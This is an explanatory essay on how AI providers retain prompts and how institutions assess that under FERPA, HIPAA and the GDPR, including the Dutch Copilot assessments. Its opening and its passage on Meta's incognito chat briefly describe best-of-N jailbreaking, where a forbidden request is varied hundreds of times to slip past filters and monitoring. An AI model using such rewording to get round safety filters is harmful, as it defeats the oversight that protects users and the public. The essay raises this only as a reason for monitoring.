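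One reason for retaining data, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops 99% of 500 variations, five get through, but a system that reviews the account's past requests would detect the other 495.

This example does not show that Anthropic needs the text, because the classifier results it already keeps under zero data retention should be enough to count blocked attempts. Storing text is easier to justify for an attack spread over many requests that each look harmless, such as a hacking campaign disguised as routine maintenance.

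By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored prompts. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a safety flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

OpenAI answered in August with Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers keep prompts on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI's software examines related exchanges together and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

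*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that Anthropic announced in September. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, and its own staff review the alerts. While Anthropic introduces the system in phases, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business.

Both companies still call these arrangements zero data retention, but the prompts are still stored. The Stack points out that Anthropic's customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A bank that uses the new arrangement has to secure and pay for this storage, and a court could order the bank to hand over the data. Under the older arrangement, neither side had to keep a copy.

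OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then store their prompts in encrypted logs that people do not normally read or, in cases of severe risk, keep flagged content and have people review it. The two companies therefore differ less than their announcements suggest. Neither announcement gives the number of attacks that only stored text could have revealed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the storage improves safety.

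### One model from several sellers

An organisation can buy the same Claude model in at least six ways, with different companies responsible for the data:

| Where the customer gets Claude | Processor | Whose retention rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud) | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's |
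| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's, with settings for each Azure subscription |

A customer who says "We use Claude through Amazon" could be using either Claude Platform on AWS or Bedrock, which have different data processors. Anthropic's business associate agreement for health data covers Claude Platform on AWS but not Bedrock, so Bedrock customers need Amazon's agreement instead. Prompts to the newest models are stored for 30 days. On Bedrock and the version that Google manages, they stay in the cloud company's environment, while on Claude Platform on AWS Anthropic handles them.

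Many organisations use a language model through another company's software. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* says that the other company's terms then govern the use of Claude. For example, the German software company BRYTER has drafted *Addendum Claude* (2026), which adds terms to its data processing agreement for customers who use Claude models in its product BEAMON AI.

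A BRYTER customer's contract is with BRYTER, not with Anthropic. Anthropic's promises cover the customer only if BRYTER's contract repeats them, and the customer must raise any objection to a new subprocessor with BRYTER. Anthropic's objection period may end before a vendor tells its customers about a new subprocessor. A vendor may also store prompts in its own database, which zero data retention at the model provider would not affect.

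### Free API tiers and personal accounts

If a teacher in Ohio uses the free tier of the Gemini API to get feedback on pupils' essays, Google's 2024 terms let the company use the essays to improve its products and have people read them. If the school pays for the API, the paid terms apply, and they don't let Google use the essays to improve its products. For a teacher in Germany, the paid terms apply on the free tier too. OpenAI has not trained on API prompts since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's terms ban training on customer data from any of its commercial services.

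Free tiers are convenient for trying out an idea, but people doing so are likely to use whatever real documents are at hand. Invented data would keep those documents out of the service.

Personal accounts pose the same risk without any programming. If a human-resources officer pastes a grievance file into her own ChatGPT Plus account, OpenAI receives it under consumer terms, which allow training by default. She pays for the subscription, but her employer has no contract with OpenAI for that data, so it cannot set a retention period, see who received the file, or delete the chat after she leaves. She can turn training off, but her employer cannot check that she has. Under the GDPR, the employer is still accountable to the colleague who made the complaint.

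Samsung restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT after a leak of sensitive company code, as Tao and colleagues note. Such a ban is hard to enforce on private phones, and an approved business account gives staff a legitimate alternative. But staff may prefer a personal account, since administrators can see what they type into a business one. Even a personal account may not stay private from the employer if it is opened with a work email address. OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists, according to ConductAtlas's summary of its policy, though the summary was written by software and nobody had checked it.

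### How private are business plans?

Business customers get contractual promises that consumers do not, and they can enforce them. By default, the provider may not train on their data. It must also act on their instructions, name its subprocessors and report breaches. But it does not promise to store nothing or to prevent anyone from reading the data. Anthropic's addendum, for example, requires the company to delete a former customer's data within 30 days but lets it keep whatever it needs "to combat harmful use of the Services".

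Auditors check part of this, mainly the security controls. Customers can also carry out audits, normally at their own expense. Anthropic must first agree to the start date, scope and confidentiality rules. Where the law allows, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. A large bank could use these rights, but few schools could afford to. The public learns little from these audits, because OpenAI treats the results as its own confidential information and Anthropic lets customers use them only to confirm compliance or satisfy regulators.

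A provider's promise not to train on business prompts is hard for customers to check. A SOC 2 report may describe controls that keep those prompts out of training systems, but a customer who wants proof would need access to the training data. An auditor can likewise test deletion software on a sample, but the customer has to trust that it works on every copy. Storing prompts in the customer's own cloud reduces the need for trust, because the customer can see the records and control the keys. The provider's computers still have to process each prompt to answer it, so the customer relies on the provider not to copy it then.

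A customer that discovers a breach may recover very little. Anthropic's standard terms limit most damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, as far as the law allows. A school that pays $300 a month could claim no more than $3,600 under that limit, even if the breach exposed every pupil's file. Large customers can negotiate better terms. The prospect of losing banks and hospitals as customers gives a provider a much stronger reason to keep its word than the damages do, but only if those customers would find out about a breach.

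## Why institutions struggle to assess these services

A business contract gives an institution promises it can enforce, but the institution still has to decide whether they are good enough for a particular set of records. Universities hold grades and research interviews, hospitals hold patients' notes, and public bodies hold files on people who had no choice about handing over their details. The people in these records did not sign the contract with the AI company, so the institution has to answer to them for what happens to their data.

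### Five questions and the duties behind them

Before staff enter protected data, an institution has to establish who is responsible for it, what the provider may do with it, who else receives it, how long each company keeps it, and whether the institution can have it deleted. Each question has a legal duty behind it:

| Question | Student records in the US (FERPA) | Patient records in the US (HIPAA) | Personal data in the EU (GDPR) |
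|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The school, which must keep direct control over a contractor's use of the records | The hospital and the provider, under a business associate agreement | The controller, with a contract that binds the processor |
| What may the provider do? | Only what the school disclosed the records for | Only what the agreement or the law permits | Only what the controller instructs |
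| Who else may receive the data? | Nobody without consent, with exceptions | Subcontractors that accept the same limits | Subprocessors that the controller has authorised |
| How long, and can it be deleted? | The rules for such contractors set no period, so the contract has to | The provider returns or destroys the data at the end, if feasible | No longer than the purpose requires; the processor deletes or returns the data at the end |

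*AI-VERDE* (2025), which describes a gateway that gives universities access to language models, goes further and claims that these laws and research data agreements often prohibit the use of outside services for sensitive data. That is too strong for FERPA and HIPAA, which set conditions that a provider can meet by contract. It is fair for some data agreements, because the data's owner can refuse to allow outside services.

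Law firms owe their clients confidentiality, so they also need to know which terms apply to a service before anyone types in a client's secrets. In Heppner, a judge relied on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy to find that a defendant could not expect confidentiality.

The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before processing starts. *Data Protection Impact Assessment Copilot Chat*, an assessment form for one of Microsoft's assistants, begins with a consultation of stakeholders and a diagram of the data flow. Most institutions can trace the data from their own computers to the provider,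 but they have much more trouble tracing where it goes from there.

### What research teams rely on

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist under which researchers should state whether participants explicitly agreed to have a language model analyse their data, whether the provider excludes the data from training or storage, and how the team met the rules on sending it abroad. According to the checklist, this is needed because a private company may keep the data indefinitely.

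Some data owners make limits on retention a condition of access. Researchers may use MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records, with OpenAI's models only if zero data retention is enabled. A team can tell immediately whether it meets this rule, but it has to trust OpenAI to honour the setting.

Other teams rely on the provider's stated terms. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a Stanford trial, approved by the university's ethics board, of a chatbot that helps people reflect on their lives. The researchers scanned all 17,930 turns of conversation from 185 participants and found no direct identifiers. They acknowledged that the text still contained indirect clues, such as schools, employers and friends' first names, so they published only paraphrases of the conversations.

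They also sent the transcript text to outside models for labelling, through the forwarding service OpenRouter. The paper justifies this on the grounds that OpenRouter's policy is not to store prompts, and that the model companies' terms exclude training and typically limit storage to 30 days. The team had no way to test these promises from OpenRouter and the model companies. The paper also states that verbatim transcripts do not leave the research team, which seems to conflict with sending the text to outside companies, unless the team meant only that it would not show the transcripts to other people. The arrangement was careful by current standards, but the model companies still received the indirect clues that had led the researchers to paraphrase their quotations.

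Asking a chatbot how its service handles data does not replace reading the terms. Christakis asked five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas typed into a chat would leak to other users. All five first called the risk very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as moving sensitive work to an offline model. These replies are poor evidence of the actual risk, because a model cannot observe what its company does with a chat afterwards.

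### One clause and thirty interviews

Suppose a researcher has interviewed 30 students about why they considered leaving university. The students talked about debt, illness and, in a few cases, suicidal thoughts. The consent form promises that only the research team will read the interviews and that students can withdraw until publication. The researcher wants to sort the transcripts by theme using an AI service whose terms include the clause "Data may be used to improve services."

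| Words | What they could mean | Question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Data" | The transcripts; de-identified copies of them; or only records such as file size and time of upload | Does "data" include the text of uploads and replies, with or without names? |
| "may be" | The provider does this now; it does it only if the customer agrees; or it is keeping the option open | Do you do this on our plan today, and will you rule it out in the contract? |
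| "used" | By software alone; by the provider's staff; or by outside contractors | Which people and companies can read the text? |
| "to improve" | Fixing faults; building safety filters; or training models | Which of these involve the text of our transcripts? |
| "services" | The product the university bought; or everything the provider sells, now or later | Could our transcripts affect a product that other customers use? |

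On the mildest reading, the provider notices that long files crash the service and fixes the fault, and the students would have no reason to object. On the harshest reading, contractors read the transcripts and the provider trains its public models on them. The university would then have broken its promise to the students, and the provider would probably count as a controller for that use under the GDPR. The university could also be in breach of FERPA if the transcripts are education records, which depends partly on whether it maintains them as records about identifiable students. A student who withdrew could have the transcript deleted, but the provider could not remove what a model had learned from it.

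The university can refuse the clause even if it doesn't accept the harshest reading, because the clause is too vague for the university to reliably keep its promise to 30 people.

A business plan would settle some of the questions in the table. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, rule out training on customers' prompts. But a safety filter might mistakenly flag an interview about suicide, and Anthropic may keep flagged prompts for up to two years even under zero data retention. The researcher would have to mention this in the consent form or keep those interviews off the service.

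The provider's terms also restrict what the university may do with the service. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared, clause by clause, the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published by November 2025. Anthropic bans using its models for systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI has a similar ban for workplaces and education. If the researcher asks the service to mark the passages where students sound anxious, that might be ordinary qualitative analysis or a forbidden inference about emotion. Davidson and colleagues found similar uncertainty for security researchers and for psychologists whose experiments involve deception. They had not yet interviewed affected researchers, so it is unclear how often such terms stop a project.

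### The Dutch review of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Dutch public bodies have documented unusually well how they tried to answer the five questions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook that can search the emails and documents a user's account can open. Microsoft negotiated with SLM Rijk, which manages the central government's relations with large software suppliers, and with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) announced the government's assessment that December, and SURF published its own at the same time.

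The assessors identified four high risks. SURF could not establish what personal data Microsoft collected about people's use of Copilot, according to Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's*. When users asked for a copy of their data, the reply was incomplete and incomprehensible. The government's contract made Microsoft a processor, but Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reported that the government's assessors found the company was processing some data outside its customers' instructions. They also did not know how long Microsoft kept "required service data", which are records of how the software runs, with codes in place of people's names. The longer Microsoft keeps these records, the more chances someone has to work out whose they are.

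SURF advised institutions to refuse permission for Copilot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025). The government gave the same advice. IBD's *Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), written for Dutch municipalities by their information-security service, adds that it was unclear how long Microsoft stored prompts and replies. It also notes that if a municipality has not labelled its sensitive files and has been careless about access rights, Copilot will treat a social worker's case notes like any other document.

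Microsoft then committed in writing that, by 4 April 2025, it would keep personal data in its diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except for data it needed for security or "other legitimate legal purposes". It also said that some fields in its replies to access requests had been empty because it did not collect any data for them.

For the next assessment, the consultancy Privacy Company recorded the network traffic of Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser. It found 208 types of telemetry event (automatic reports that software sends to its maker), according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. The assessors had to rely on Microsoft's statements about how long it kept this data.

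Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (September 2025) reported two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's replies and the 18-month retention period. SURF dropped its advice against all use and recommended restraint. Privacy Company wrote that some of Microsoft's measures were not yet enough or "cannot yet be verified". It also wrote that the low risks were low only if institutions took their own precautions, including blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, writing a policy on generative AI and monitoring the quality of work produced with it.

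The negotiations did more to inform the buyers about data retention than to shorten it. In December 2024 the retention period was unknown. By September 2025 it was known to be 18 months, which the assessors considered excessive. A university could shorten it for one lecturer only by deleting the lecturer's account or no longer using Microsoft 365.

*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, May 2026) gives Microsoft's account of the latest reassessment, which left the same two medium risks in place and still allowed use in government and education. Kimmijser also calls Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands to have undergone a full DPIA. This is doubtful, because Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) had covered a Dutch AI service for education eight months earlier. Kimmijser may not count that review as full, because it took place during development, before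 the accuracy of the service's answers could be tested.

SLM Rijk and SURF had the bargaining power of a national government and an entire education sector. Other public bodies have repeated much of their work for the same product. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2024), drafted a 169-page assessment for its own use of Copilot. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), by the Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is 245 pages long and reached its second version within three months. The Dutch update is 217 pages long. A village school or a small law firm could not do this much work for one product, let alone for every AI tool its staff want to try.

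Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a ready-made assessment that they can adapt, based broadly on a template from the Irish regulator. It should save them a lot of work, since Microsoft knows its own data flows better than its customers do. But a customer that only copies the text is relying on Microsoft's description of its own service. The Dutch assessors found the most serious problems by comparing such descriptions with what they could observe.

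### Where the ambiguity comes from

An institution's unanswered questions usually come from one of five kinds of gap in the documents, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind of gap | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined words | "Improve services" | A list of the data and uses that the words cover |
| Exceptions | Microsoft's 18-month limit does not apply to data it keeps for security | A maximum period for each exception |
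| Conflicting documents | OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, while the company promotes ChatGPT Health | A statement of which document prevails |
| Unilateral changes | Anthropic excluded its newest models from ordinary zero data retention | A right to keep the old terms until the contract ends |
| Silence | Privacy policies from Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not disclose whether deleting a user's data also removes it from the training data | A written answer from the provider |

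Undefined words should be the easiest problem to fix, because a provider that knows what it does can write it down. Exceptions are harder, because few hospitals would want a provider to erase evidence of a break-in after 30 days. The customer therefore cannot ask the provider to remove the security exception, but it can ask for a maximum retention period and for notice when the provider applies the exception to its data.

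Davidson and colleagues found that two companies' terms conflicted with their marketing. According to OpenAI's terms, its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating illness, but the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Anthropic classes healthcare as a high-risk use that requires human oversight, and in the same month it announced Claude for Healthcare, which helps with insurance approvals and clinical trials. A company can sell software for hospital paperwork and disclaim responsibility for diagnoses without contradiction. But a nurse's request to check a dose falls somewhere between paperwork and treatment, and the hospital would have to guess whether the terms cover it.

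Changes to a provider's terms cause the most trouble for long projects. If a provider tightens its terms in the second year of a funded three-year study, the university's team may have to change its methods or its model and must still deliver the results it promised the funder. Davidson and colleagues expect universities would need staff to watch for such changes, and they consider it unsustainable for funders to follow every provider's terms.

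### Disclosure forms and transparency indexes

A standard disclosure form would have every provider answer the same questions in the same order, so a hospital could compare the answers without searching through help pages. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, is the closest thing to a trial of this idea. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, giving a point for each item that a company adequately disclosed. Two people separately scored every item and agreed on 89.4% of them. The average score was 41 out of 100.

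Some companies did answer specific questions. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that received their draft scores clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 items each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. But filling in the form was voluntary, and only 7 of the 23 companies approached (30%) agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company objected that this type of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses. Unlike the researchers, a large buyer could require a company to fill in the form as a condition of sale.

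The team itself overlooked relevant information in companies' public documents, which also helps to explain why institutions do. For six companies that did not submit reports, both the researchers and an AI agent searched these documents. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 items per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. A purchasing officer with only an afternoon for the task would presumably overlook much more. The agent also returned irrelevant passages, so someone with expertise had to check its results.

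The index is a much less helpful guide to how companies treat user data than its headings suggest. The "usage data" category contains five items, on which the companies averaged 25%. Four of them concern statistics such as how many people use a model, in which countries and for what. Only one concerns the policy on retention and deletion. Google scored 0% in this category. Anthropic scored 60%, in large part because it has published research on what people do with Claude. Two more items, listed under training data, cover which products supply user data for training and how users learn of it.

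Three items out of 100 therefore deal directly with the questions a hospital would ask. A company also earns the point for disclosing its practice, whether or not the practice is good. The entries for those three items are more useful to someone choosing a service than the totals. Microsoft declined to take part and has no score, so the index would not have helped the Dutch buyers.

### Audits and negotiated clauses

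A form or an index records what a company chooses to disclose, and an audit can test whether those disclosures are true. The Dutch reviews were partly audits, but Privacy Company could test the services only from outside, through network traffic and access requests. An auditor with access to the provider's systems could directly check whether the provider deletes user data and whether it trains models on it, which are the questions institutions most often have to leave unanswered.

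Audits also go out of date. Microsoft added its Workplace Harms filter, which is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their messages, during the Dutch talks. By September 2025 it had published four sentences about the filter's purpose. SURF planned to reassess the product after six months, once Microsoft had put its promised measures in place. One audit for a whole sector would be much cheaper than one for each school, but the schools would have to trust the auditor, because Microsoft has kept the details of some of its improvements confidential.

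A buyer can enforce negotiated clauses. Microsoft's commitments to the Dutch government had deadlines, so the government could tell whether Microsoft had missed one. But the buyer still has to verify that the provider complies, and a clause with an open-ended exception can add almost no protection. Most institutions are also too small to negotiate.

To get round this, Davidson and colleagues suggest that providers attach a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms for universities. It would explicitly permit genuine research on sensitive subjects, with ethical oversight, much as academic licences do for software and datasets. The researcher with 30 interviews would then know that she may look for signs of anxiety in them. She would still need to find out how the interviews are stored and who receives them, which the proposal does not cover.

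### Running the model in-house

An institution can avoid most of these questions by running a model on its own machines. It then decides what to log and when to delete the logs, and its engineers can monitor the network to confirm that no prompts leave the institution. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends that institutions consider local models or their own AI infrastructure for sensitive biomedical data. It also lists de-identification and replacing real patients' records with synthetic ones as options.

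Running a model locally requires hardware and skilled staff, and it limits the choice of models. Only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index had published the weights of their flagship model, which an institution needs to run it. The institution also becomes responsible for security, and a hospital with poorly protected servers could put its patients at more risk than a well-run cloud service would. No one else watches for misuse, so if a member of staff used the local model to plan a fraud, only the hospital's own monitoring could reveal it.

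Gateways such as AI-VERDE are a compromise. Staff and students reach commercial models through the university's system, so the provider cannot track individual users. For the most sensitive work, the gateway connects to a secure environment for health data. Hiding the user's account does little to protect the students in the interview transcripts, however, because the commercial provider still receives the text. EduGenAI, the Dutch service for education, also offers several models in one place. Privacy Company's assessment of it listed 12 known data-protection risks, so institutions that build their own services still have to assess them.

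### Services the provider cannot read

Some companies have tried to build services that keep even the company from seeing users' data, so that users don't have to rely on a promise of confidentiality. Apple's Private Cloud Compute was an early example, in 2024. Meta launched Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations."

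Meta's system runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the server's administrators cannot inspect. Before sending a message, the phone checks a record, signed by the chip, of which software the server is running. If that software is approved, the phone encrypts the message so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The server keeps nothing after answering.

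This would let an institution verify much more than a contract does, because its devices could refuse to send data to a server running the wrong software. The institution would still have to trust the chipmakers (AMD and Nvidia in Meta's first version), and someone independent would have to check the approved software for flaws. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) concluded in August that the mode suits sensitive personal questions better than a normal AI chat, but that outsiders had yet to settle some questions about it.

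Christakis proposes Sealed Mode, a protected setting for health conversations that would combine such technology with rules on training, advertising and human access. Christakis considers independent checks essential and describes several ways to provide them. Companies could declare their own compliance, as they do with end-to-end encryption, or submit to certification against a technical standard. Data-protection authorities could also oversee a formal seal, for which the GDPR already has a procedure. A seal would help small institutions most, because the certifier would do the kind of assessment that filled hundreds of pages when the Dutch assessors did it, whereas with a self-declaration these institutions would find the services about as hard to assess as they do now.

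The main drawback of hiding conversations from the provider is the loss of safety monitoring. As Christakis points out, a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. Good Morning America's *Meta launches WhatsApp incognito mode* reports that Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, refuse harmful requests and eventually stop responding. These safeguards work within one conversation, so if someone rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times in separate chats, no system outside the protected area has a record of the failed attempts. If a user describes a plan to kill people, nobody at the company can read it and decide whether to call the police.

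Meta's mode is also a poor fit for institutions for more ordinary reasons. It accepts only typed text, and its chats disappear by default, whereas hospitals have to keep clinical records and researchers need to show how they reached their results. A university that gave students such an assistant would not learn that one of them had written about suicide, though some students would confide in it because the university would not find out.

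Institutions could keep the records themselves without the provider seeing any of the text. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer roughly this arrangement to some business customers who use their newest models. Monitoring continues, but the customer's own staff have to read the alerts. Most schools don't have a security team that can do this at night and on weekends, as a bank probably does.
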